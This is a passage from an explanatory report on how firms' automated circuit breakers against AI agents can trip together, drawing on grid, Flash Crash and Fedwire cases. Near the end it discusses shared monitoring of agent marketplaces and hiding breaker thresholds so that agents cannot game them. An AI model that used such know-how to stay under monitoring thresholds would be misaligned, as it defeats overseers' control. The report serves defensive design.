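Backup suppliers are therefore valuable against scattered false trips and worthless against a trigger that reaches all of them.

The other measure asks whether firms can still reach one another by any path at all. Take a very large network whose links join firms at random, with c links per firm on average. Anyone who follows a link to a firm finds, on average, c further links there. If breakers have cut a share p of all links at random, c(1 − p) of those are still open. A large connected part of the network survives only while

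```
c × (1 - p) > 1
```

Below that point, paths run out faster than they branch, and the network falls apart into small groups. With four links per firm, this happens once breakers have cut three quarters of the links. The share S of firms in the largest connected part solves S = 1 − e^(−c(1 − p)S), which for c = 4 gives:

| Links cut | Firms in the largest connected part | Pairs of firms that can reach each other through it |
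|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 25% | 94% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 63% |
| 60% | 64% | 41% |
| 70% | 31% | 10% |
| 75% | Almost none | Almost none |

Cutting the first quarter of the links does little damage to the network, but it collapses when between 60 and 75 per cent have been cut. A firm watching only its own links would get little warning.

The two measures can differ widely. With half the links cut, 80 per cent of firms are still in the connected part, but an order that needs six particular links gets through only 1.6 per cent of the time. The share of firms in the connected part suits goods or information that can take any path, while the share of orders that get through suits work that depends on named partners, such as a negotiated contract.

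The second formula is also close to the earlier condition for a failure to spread. If harm crosses every open link, cutting links at random stops it only when the trading network has also broken into disconnected parts. Breakers normally avoid this because they cut links near the fault and leave the rest of the network alone. A common trigger removes that advantage because it trips breakers far from the fault as well as near it.

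Real networks aren't random, however. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, studied Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. The five most active banks sent nearly half of all payments by value, and the top ten sent over 60 per cent. Such a network can lose many small links and still work, but a trigger that makes everyone cut off one of those five banks does far more damage than the formula implies.

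### Three voltage dips in Virginia

The clearest case of a common trigger comes from a power grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line. Within seconds, large data centres nearby started to disconnect themselves from the grid, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand in all. The *Incident Review* from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, one of the continent's main grids, but Stradford (2025) places the event in Virginia.

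The power line's protection worked as intended. It cut the line off within a fraction of a second, then switched it back on to test whether the fault had cleared, much as a half-open software breaker does. It was set to try reconnecting three times from each end. But the fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short dip in voltage across the area.

Many data centres count these dips. Their owners told NERC that a typical rule is three dips within one minute. When that happens, the site moves to its backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. The times that NERC recorded show how the rule met the line's six faults:

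| Dip | Seconds since the first | Length in milliseconds | Dips in the last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

At the third voltage dip, about 1,260 megawatts left the grid at once and did not return for hours. By then the voltage had been low for a total of 166 milliseconds.

The cut protected the data centres' computers and cooling equipment, which are sensitive to voltage disturbances, but it disturbed the grid. Power stations were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that neither rise had endangered the grid this time, but operators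 had always planned for the sudden loss of power stations, not of customers. NERC also warned that a large group of sites reconnecting at once could cause further problems.

The case is useful for firms because neither rule was faulty. It makes sense to retry a line, since many faults clear within moments, and for a data centre to leave an unstable supply. But each time one party's retry failed, the other parties' breakers counted another failure. The same thing could happen if a supplier's agent kept coming back from an outage and failing again. Customers whose breakers count outages would record a single fault as three failures, and would all reach a count of three at the same moment.

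It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when a line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centres to drop more than 3,000 megawatts, about 3 per cent of demand on the regional grid. In a Power Magazine commentary, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia blames the way the industry grew. Companies copied reference designs from one site to the next, so their protection trips together. He bases that diagnosis on the 2024 investigation and cites no inquiry into the 2026 event. He says nobody had corrected the problem because moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive, so owners chose cautious settings. A firm deciding when its breaker should cut off a supplier's agent faces much the same incentive, since most of the harm from a needless cut may fall on others.

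### Buyers who stopped buying

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At about 2:32 p.m., one trader began selling E-mini futures, which follow an index of 500 large companies, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. The trader's sales averaged 9 per cent of the volume in that contract until about 2:51, and continued even as the price recovered.

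Firms that trade automatically all day would ordinarily have bought much of what others were selling on May 6, 2010, but many of their systems had built-in breakers. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how these systems paused when prices moved past preset limits, and people at each firm then had to decide whether to keep trading. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew from the market entirely.

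The pauses protected the firms from trading on wrong data, which they told regulators was their biggest concern. They had good reason to worry, because a sudden crash and a broken data feed can look alike from inside one firm. A trader who earns a tenth of a cent per share and overpays by $10 on 1,000 shares loses $10,000, the profit on ten million shares. A witness testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the rational thing for such a firm to do is to stop until it understands the problem.

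Many buyers, however, had withdrawn while others were still trying to sell. About 86 per cent of securities never fell more than 10 per cent below their 2:40 price. The other 14 per cent fell further, and some traded at one cent. The one-cent prices came from "stub quotes". Exchanges expected certain firms always to offer both a buying and a selling price, so a firm that didn't want to trade could meet the rule by offering to buy at a cent. Orders to sell at any price used up the real offers and were then filled at these placeholder prices. An agent told to accept the best remaining offer could make the same mistake when most of its usual partners have withdrawn.

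After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. Firms that deal with each other directly have no central body that can cancel their transactions.

US exchanges also had a breaker between themselves, called self-help. An exchange normally has to send orders to whichever other exchange offers the best price, but it may stop if that exchange repeatedly fails to answer within one second. Two exchanges cut off a third, NYSE Arca, in the minutes before 2:40. The CFTC and SEC at first suspected that this had made the crash worse, partly because NYSE Arca listed almost all exchange-traded funds, which made up about 70 per cent of the worst-hit securities. In their final report, they concluded that self-help had not been a significant factor.

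At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's own system stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price rebounded afterwards. That pause stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' separate pauses had removed mainly buyers. Whether a halt helps depends partly on what the halted firm would have done next. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, halting helped because the halted agents would otherwise have sold, but in 2010 some of the traders who halted were needed as buyers.

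US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares after the crash. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, found from Nasdaq records that these pauses tend to interrupt a run of falling or rising prices and help the market find a new price, but don't calm trading. Nobody knows how much of the damage on 6 May the firms' own pauses caused, because the afternoon can't be rerun without them.

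### Banks that stop paying everyone

Eisenbach and colleagues simulated a cyberattack that leaves one of the five most active banks on Fedwire able to receive payments but unable to send any for a whole day. They took the system's actual payments from 2018, about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and removed those the bank had sent. They repeated the calculation for each of the five banks and each day of the year.

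A bank counts as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fall more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. In the first scenario, every other bank keeps paying as usual. On average, 6 per cent of banks are impaired, but these include some of the largest, so they hold 38 per cent of all bank assets outside the attacked bank. The later journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the share of the network at 31 per cent.

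In the second version, each bank has a breaker. It keeps track of how much more it has paid out than it has received since the day began:

```
deficit = payments sent today - payments received today
if deficit >= the bank's largest deficit in 2018:
    send nothing to anyone for the rest of the day
```

Economists call this liquidity hoarding. In the simulation it raised the average damage by about 1 per cent, because banks that protected their own reserves deprived other banks of money they were expecting. The effect on payments was much larger, with banks that nobody had attacked withholding an average of about three quarters of a day's US economic output. Including the attacked bank's own payments, the total exceeded two and a half days' output.

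The breakers therefore protected almost nothing by the researchers' own measure, and they stopped a great deal of business because they also cut payments between healthy banks. When British banks stop paying a bank with a technical fault, they go on paying one another. In the earlier example of five banks, the four healthy ones still exchange £120 million an hour after such a cut, but they would exchange nothing if each stopped paying everyone. Eisenbach and colleagues note that banks that knew of the fault and stopped paying only the attacked bank would be better off.

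A bank may not know where the trouble started. From outside, a bank that can't pay looks the same as one that has decided not to, so a bank trying to cut off the source can easily cut off one that is only withholding payments. Cyberattacks make the source harder to identify, because the victim may delay disclosing the attack. A firm whose suppliers' agents all stop responding within an hour would have the same difficulty finding the source.

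The rule is an assumption, since the researchers couldn't observe how banks would react to an attack like this. It may overstate the response, because banks held ample reserves in 2018, or understate it, because about half of Fedwire's participants keep paying in the model whatever happens.

A separate calculation, without hoarding, considers an attack that disables a technology company serving several large and medium-sized banks. If none of the company's clients can send payments, 60 per cent of the network by assets is impaired on average. Existing research on financial contagion mostly maps who lends to whom, which would not show that these banks are connected through a shared supplier.

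### When different models make the same mistake

Whether agents raise the risk of simultaneous cutoffs depends largely on how often they err together. Firms that use the same model for their agents, or the same anomaly detector for their breakers, can expect many of the same false trips when they receive the same input. The evidence so far suggests that choosing a different vendor helps less than a firm might hope.

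The three models that Wang and Saxena tested came from different companies (OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google), but all three sold their entire holding after one fake headline. They did the same when shown the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Human investors believed that release too, so making the same mistake together isn't unique to language models. The difference was in the timing, because all the agents' orders in the simulated market arrived within a single round of decisions, and each agent sold everything in one order.

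Their review of earlier research supports this, citing work that found correlated errors across language models in general and other work in which eight models' share-price predictions moved together. In a simulated market by Ross and colleagues, traders run by language models mispriced assets together after reading the same misleading commentary, and more capable models behaved more alike. If that holds elsewhere, better models won't by themselves make shared triggers rarer.

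The most striking figure they cite comes from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what this implies. If every pair of n models has errors with the same correlation r, averaging their answers is as good as averaging the answers of this many independent models:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)
```

When the correlation r is about 0.68, ten models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and 100 models would be equivalent to about 1.5. A marketplace whose members use ten vendors might therefore have little more protection against a shared error than one where everybody uses the same vendor. This is a rough guide at best, because forecasting an event differs from judging a counterparty, and models could agree less when they look for fraud. None of these studies measured breakers or detectors at different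 firms.

Firms that share a model may still not trip together. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, as Reid and colleagues point out, so two firms that give the same model different instructions can get different answers to the same question. Their agents also see different messages, since a supplier's quote to one customer doesn't usually reach another. This variation probably keeps many borderline errors from happening at every firm at once. It offers less protection against input that everyone reads and that strongly favors one response, such as the fake headline.

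Firms whose agents use different models can still behave alike if they copy the same design. Wang and Saxena note that builders of trading agents tend to copy a few published designs, the most popular of which has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the 15 designs they reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to decide. Firms that build on the same design inherit the same gaps, much as data centres inherited the three-dip rule. Trading agents are already in use, and the broker Robinhood reported that they ran more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026.

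### Would different thresholds help?

If identical rules make breakers trip together, firms could use different rules. The record of the six voltage dips allows a rough test of this remedy. A data centre that waited for five dips in a minute, or for three within 15 seconds, would have stayed on the grid. One that counted dips less than a second apart as a single event would have left at the fourth dip, about five seconds later than the others.

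If the 1,260 megawatts had been split evenly among those three rules and the usual one, 315 megawatts would have disconnected at the third dip and 315 at the fourth, and the other half would have stayed connected. That assumes the equipment at those sites could have withstood the extra dips, which NERC did not test. Different designs did behave differently that evening. Some sites with batteries returned to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered, while backup systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine typically need someone to switch them back.

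How much variety helps depends on the size of the shock. Imagine 100 firms that use the same platform, each with a breaker that trips when the platform's error rate reaches a certain level. In one case every firm chooses 25 per cent. In the other, the firms' thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 50 per cent:

| Highest error rate | Firms that trip, same threshold | Firms that trip, varied thresholds |
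|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 25 |
| 30% | 100 | 50 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 |

If firms set their breakers at different thresholds, a medium shock causes half as many cuts as it would with a shared threshold, but a mild shock causes some cuts that a shared threshold would have avoided. A severe shock trips every breaker either way. If the error rate climbs by one point a minute, though, breakers with different thresholds trip over 40 minutes instead of all at once, which gives the platform time to react and its substitutes time to add capacity. If the platform fails within a second, varying the thresholds makes no difference.

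Variety can also do harm when firms react to one another's cuts. Suppose ten firms all trade with each other, and one stops for its own reasons. If each of the others would stop only after losing three partners, no other firm stops. Now suppose their limits differ, so that the second firm stops after losing one partner, the third after losing two, and so on up to the tenth, which stops after losing nine. Each stop then brings the next firm to its limit until all ten have stopped, even though the average limit has risen from three to five.

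The simulated banks partly followed this pattern. Each bank's limit was its largest deficit of 2018, so the limits differed and the banks did not all stop at the same moment. A few banks began hoarding first, and others stopped later, partly because the earlier ones had. Hoarding spread faster in the afternoon, when more payments fell due.

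## Settings and signals that let separate breakers work together

A firm can reduce the harm its breakers do to others by adjusting its own settings and by telling counterparties what it is doing. Many ready-made settings come from software that spreads requests over several copies of a service. Envoy, an open-source program of this kind, "ejects" servers that appear faulty, meaning it stops sending them requests. Because the servers usually do the same job for one operator, Envoy's settings suit a group of counterparties that can replace one another, such as ten suppliers of the same part, better than partners with different roles.

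### A cap on cuts

By default, Envoy ejects a server after five errors in a row but ejects at most 10 per cent of a group, according to its reference page *Outlier detection (proto)*. The cap prevents ejections from overloading the remaining servers, but any further faulty servers still receive requests.

If a cap let each firm cut at most 10 per cent of its links, all the firms together could cut at most 20 per cent, because the firm at either end can cut a link. Even a sparse trading network usually survives that. But if a supplier has fifty customers, each could use one of its permitted cuts on that supplier, which would then lose all its trade. So the cap protects a firm's own supply but does little to protect the firms it trades with.

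A strict 10 per cent cap on ejections would stop a firm with nine suppliers from cutting off any of them, because one supplier is about 11 per cent of the total. Envoy has an option that always allows one ejection, but it is off by default.

Envoy can also compare servers with one another and eject any whose success rate is more than 1.9 standard deviations below the group's average. If 8 of 40 servers fail every request and the others fail none, this rule flags all eight. If nine fail, it flags none, because the failures have lowered the average and widened the spread. Flagging none is useful when a shared fault affects every server and cutting them off would achieve nothing, but it is dangerous when an attacker controls a quarter of the group. The rule also needs at least 100 requests per server every ten seconds, far more than most firms send to a supplier's agent.

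### Ignoring the alarms

As a second safeguard, Envoy ignores health checks when fewer than half the servers in a group are available. It then sends requests to every server, or to none if the operator prefers. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that this keeps failures from cascading through the group as the load on the remaining servers rises.

Sending requests to every server makes sense if the servers still answer some of them. Sending no requests suits a service that either works or fails completely, because it removes the load sooner. An operator can turn the rule off by setting the threshold to zero.

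If Envoy has a backup group, it sends traffic there before it ignores the checks. When half of the main group is available, that half keeps 70 per cent of the traffic and the backup gets 30 per cent. Envoy ignores the checks only if the groups together can't carry all the traffic. A firm could do the same with its second-choice suppliers, if they have spare capacity.

With the default cap, ejections alone can never trigger the panic rule, because they leave 90 per cent of the group available. Only separate health checks or a higher cap can trigger it. A firm that copies the panic rule without noticing this may have a safeguard that never starts.

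The panic rule can also take effect when nobody wants it. Lazovskiy (2023), in *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*, reported that Envoy kept sending connections to a database server he had stopped. His group consisted of a main server and its standbys, and apparently only the main one counted as healthy. Another user replied that the panic rule was the likely cause and suggested turning it off. A firm's breaker could likewise send orders to all its suppliers at night because most of them are closed.

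### Twenty-five alarms in a minute

Suppose a firm buys similar goods from 40 suppliers. It sends them 1,000 orders an hour, 25 to each, and each can take up to 35. Within one minute, 25 of the 40 suppliers look faulty.

Without a cap, the firm cuts off all 25. The other 15 can take only 525 orders, so 475 go unfilled. With a 10 per cent cap, the firm cuts off four suppliers and the remaining 36 receive about 28 orders each, which is within their limits. The table gives the hourly cost if an unfilled order loses the firm $20 in profit and an order to a compromised supplier loses it $200:

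| What has happened | Cut off all 25 | Cut off at most 4 | Ignore the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | $9,500 | $0 | $0 |
| The 25 are down | $9,500 | $9,500, plus delays | $9,500, plus delays |
| The 25 are compromised | $9,500 | $117,000 | $125,000 |

The second row assumes that the firm resends failed orders to the 15 working suppliers until they are full. In the third row, the cap keeps 21 compromised suppliers connected, and they receive 583 orders an hour. In the version of the rule that Envoy's *Outlier detection* describes, the software checks the cap each time it finds a faulty server, so it removes the first few it flags rather than the worst ones.

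If the only possibilities are a false alarm and a compromise, the cap is cheaper on average only when the chance of a compromise is below about 8 per cent. That threshold depends on the two costs. If a bad order lost the firm only $20, the cap would be the better choice in most cases.

The firm can soon check which explanation is right. Because so many alarms in a minute almost certainly have a single cause, the firm can learn a good deal about all 25 suppliers by telephoning two or three of them. Cutting off all 25 for ten minutes while someone checks costs about $1,600, compared with about $19,000 for leaving 21 compromised suppliers connected for that time.

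A cap is reasonable for timeouts and error messages, which may come from the firm's own network. Envoy can count such local failures separately, although it doesn't by default. Forged identities, false invoices and attempts to plant instructions should trip the breaker regardless of the cap, and a person should hear about them at once.

### Spreading out cuts and returns

If many firms' breakers cut off a supplier together and have the same waiting time, they also retry together. Suppose 200 customers' breakers trip at once and each sends one trial request after 60 seconds. The supplier has recovered and can answer 20 requests a second, but the customers wait only two seconds for an answer. It answers 40 trials in time, and the other 160 customers treat it as still down. They all try again a minute later, and another 40 succeed. The last customers reconnect four minutes after the first trial,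 even if orders from those already reconnected take up no capacity.

If each breaker instead picks a random waiting time between 60 and 120 seconds, about three trials arrive each second and the supplier can answer them all. This adds an average of 30 seconds to the wait. Envoy can add a random spread to its ejection times for this reason, but the default is zero. Its ejection time also grows by 30 seconds with each ejection, up to five minutes, so programs that ejected a server together would keep returning to it together unless their operators changed the random spread.

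A firm can spread out cuts in a similar way. Envoy lets an operator set the chance that it ejects a server it has flagged as faulty. Suppose 50 customers of one supplier set this to 50 per cent, and each breaker decides afresh after every five failures. About 25 cut the supplier off after five failures, 12 or 13 more after ten, and about 6 more after 15. The supplier gets a warning while it still has customers. But the customers who stay connected have more failed orders, so random cutting is a poor answer to fraud.

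### Refusals that explain themselves

A breaker that silently drops messages looks like a fault from the other side. If a buyer's breaker cuts off a supplier's agent without notice, the supplier sees only timeouts, and its own breaker may trip against the buyer. The two breakers can then keep each other open until their trial periods happen to overlap. The buyer's trial request fails because the supplier's breaker is refusing everything, and the buyer's breaker opens again before the supplier's trial request arrives, so that one fails too.

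A stated refusal prevents the second cut. It might look like this:

```
result:      refused before processing
reason:      deliveries overdue
applies to:  new orders only
try again:   14:20 UTC
cause:       7F3A
contact:     purchasing operations desk
```

From the first line, the sender knows it can safely send the order elsewhere, because this firm has not begun work on it. KubeMQ, which makes messaging software, marks agents' replies in a similar way to separate requests an agent never handled from those it processed and then rejected. The retry time saves both sides pointless trial requests, though the refusing firm should give different senders slightly different times so that they don't all retry at once.

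The HTTP status code a supplier uses to refuse excess orders can affect whether a breaker cuts it off. Codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed, while 429 means that the sender has made too many requests. Envoy's rule of five errors in a row counts codes from 500 to 599, so a supplier could be cut off after five refusals in a row with code 503, whereas refusals with code 429 would not count.

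Stating the reason for a refusal can show an attacker which action gave it away, so a refusal for suspected fraud should include only a broad reason and a person to contact. A broken supplier could also claim to be busy so that nobody counts its failures. A buyer can guard against this by accepting the supplier's first two retry times and counting a third refusal as a fault.

### What agent protocols carry

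The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out an open standard for messages between agents that can't see each other's internal workings. A unit of work, called a task, can end as "failed" or "rejected", so a breaker can count failures and leave out refusals. Checking and cancelling a task are separate operations from sending a message, so a tripped breaker can block new tasks while still letting both firms check or cancel open ones, though under the specification a cancellation may not succeed.

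In A2A, a rejected task can't accept further messages, so an agent must start a new task with a new ID to try again. A retry limit that counts by task ID would miss these retries. Counting by A2A's optional identifier for groups of related tasks would catch them if the sender fills it in honestly.

Support for stated refusals is weaker. AGNTCY's *a2a-lf 0.2.4*, a software library for the first major version of the A2A protocol, lists nine A2A-specific error codes for problems such as a missing task or an unsupported content type. None of them means "you have reached your limit" or "we have cut you off deliberately". A2A treats an exceeded rate limit as a system error, alongside a lost database connection, and gives 500 and 503 as example HTTP status codes for such errors. A caller's breaker is likely to count those codes as faults. A server may add a retry time, but doesn't have to.

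Vendors have filled the gap in different ways:

- AWS adds its own code, −32053, for throttled agents on its platform, along with web code 429.
- Kong's *Rate limit A2A traffic* shows how to put a limit in front of an agent with Kong's gateway, which also answers with 429. If callers don't have to identify themselves, the gateway counts by internet address, so firms that share an address share a limit.
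- KubeMQ uses −32003 for an unavailable agent. In A2A, the same number means that the agent doesn't support a type of notification.

KubeMQ uses the error code −32001 for a timeout, but A2A uses it for a task that doesn't exist. A breaker that reads only the number could therefore treat an error about an old, deleted task as a sign that the supplier is down. The contributor madankumarpichamuthu has proposed a rate-limiting extension for A2A that both the calling and the answering agent could use. Until firms agree on such an extension, they need to list in their contracts which codes mean a fault and which mean a refusal.

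A2A covers only part of a purchase. Agents reach their tools through another protocol, MCP. Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* reports that one foundation hosts both A2A and MCP, but that commerce protocols such as AP2 remain outside it. For a refusal to mean the same thing from quote to payment, more than one organisation would have to agree on its meaning.

### One cause, one count

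The "cause" line in the example refusal is a root-cause notice, a type of signal that worked well in simulations of internet routing. It lets a retailer's breaker count one fault instead of 12 when four distributors each cancel three offers because one manufacturer has failed.

The notice can carry a random number that the manufacturer issues when its fault begins, so that distributors don't have to reveal who supplies them. The retailer learns that the 12 cancellations have the same cause, but not which manufacturer is at fault. It may still guess, particularly if only one manufacturer makes the product.

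A dishonest distributor could also misuse the notice by attaching a real cause number to unrelated failures of its own. A signature on the notice shows who issued the number but doesn't prove that the numbered cause led to a given failure. A retailer can limit the abuse by accepting a notice as an excuse only for a set time, say an hour, and by comparing the notice with what other distributors report.

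Reid and colleagues describe a related technique called taint tracing, which tags each instruction or piece of data with its origin and keeps the tag through every handoff. This helps firms find the source of false information, while a cause number helps them learn why goods are missing. Taint tracing works only if every firm in the chain preserves the tags, but the incident reports that a marketplace can require are useful even if some firms don't submit them.

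### Agreed ranges for thresholds

Many firms may end up with the same breaker settings without agreeing on them. AWS gives companies that build agents the examples of a 50 per cent error rate within 60 seconds, five timeouts in a row and a new attempt every 30 seconds. The 50 per cent threshold matches Resilience4j's default, and the timeout count and 30-second interval resemble Envoy's. AWS advises readers to adapt the numbers to each service, but firms that copy them will tend to cut off and resume calls at the same time.

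Thresholds that differ widely bring the opposite risk, that firms stop one after another. Firms can compromise by agreeing on a narrower range. Suppose 100 firms that share a platform spread their thresholds evenly between error rates of 20 and 35 per cent. If the error rate rises to 20 per cent, almost none of their breakers trip, whereas 25 would trip with the earlier spread of 10 to 50 per cent. If it rises to 30 per cent, 67 trip, whereas all 100 would trip if every firm had chosen 25 per cent.

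Much of the protection against chains of stops comes from the lower end of the range. In the earlier example, where ten firms stopped in turn, the first to stop had a limit of one lost partner. If all ten had agreed not to stop for fewer than three lost partners, the first stop would not have led any other firm to stop.

Such a floor makes cautious firms take more risk than they would choose. They might accept that risk for timeouts but not for fraud, so the agreement should cover only faults that do little harm per message. Competing buyers who agree on when to drop a supplier may also raise questions under competition law, which is a reason to let a standards body or a marketplace set the numbers.

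Offenders can also use a published threshold to learn how far they can go. Reid and colleagues want the triggers of shared breakers hidden from participants so that agents can't exploit them, and *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends withholding details of monitoring from the agents in a market. Publishing only a range lets firms coordinate while preserving most of this secrecy, since each firm can draw its own threshold at random within the range and not disclose it. An offender can still stay safely below the bottom of the range.

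### Local or shared breakers

Reid and colleagues argue that controls on collective effects mostly belong in a shared framework, such as a marketplace's rules and systems, because agents acting separately in the same market affect one another through it and no single agent sees the whole. They propose that when agents together overuse a shared resource, the marketplace should first limit their rates, then throttle them further, and finally pause the system.

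*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, addresses a different risk, that many agents of limited ability could together acquire capabilities that none has alone, and that nobody might notice at first. In the controlled market it proposes, a shared system would monitor all activity for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking most of the computing resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would begin locally, with higher transaction charges or rate limits for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market, and could escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity.

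The same paper proposes dividing the market into compartments. An agent that runs code could not directly contact one that holds data, and its request would have to pass through a slow, monitored gateway. This bulkhead separates types of work, whereas a firm's own bulkheads separate its counterparties. The paper also recommends procedures for safely resuming work after an interruption that proves unnecessary. It gives no threshold values and reports no tests of the design.

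One reason to leave breakers with each firm is speed. In the earlier network with five links per firm, breakers had to trip within 3 minutes 20 seconds on average to stop harm that took ten minutes to cross a link. A firm's own breaker can act on the first bad message it detects. A shared monitor could also be fast enough if it collected figures every minute, but not if it had to wait 15 minutes for a committee.

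Local breakers also work in open environments, where no shared authority exists. Reid and colleagues recommend them there, but note that choosing the thresholds isn't simple. If a shared breaker trips in error or an attacker takes control of it, every member stops at once, while an error in one firm's breaker affects only that firm's trade.

Supporters of shared breakers can reply that speed is little help to a firm that can't detect the problem. Suppose suppliers across a marketplace accept 10 per cent fewer orders than usual. If each buyer's acceptance rate normally varies by 15 per cent from day to day, no buyer would notice the drop. But if the marketplace averages the figures of 100 buyers whose variations are independent, the normal variation falls to 1.5 per cent and the drop is easy to see.

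This reply supports shared measurement more than shared control. The marketplace could publish the figure and let each firm decide how to respond. But firms may still cut connections too readily when others bear most of the harm, as the data centres in Virginia did, and better information doesn't change that incentive. A marketplace can address it by requiring members to accept a cap on cuts or a minimum threshold, while letting each firm choose whom to cut off.

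If the marketplace publishes its measurements as a figure that rises gradually, firms with different thresholds can respond at different times. A simple public "danger" warning would reach every breaker at once and could cause the mass disconnection it was meant to prevent.
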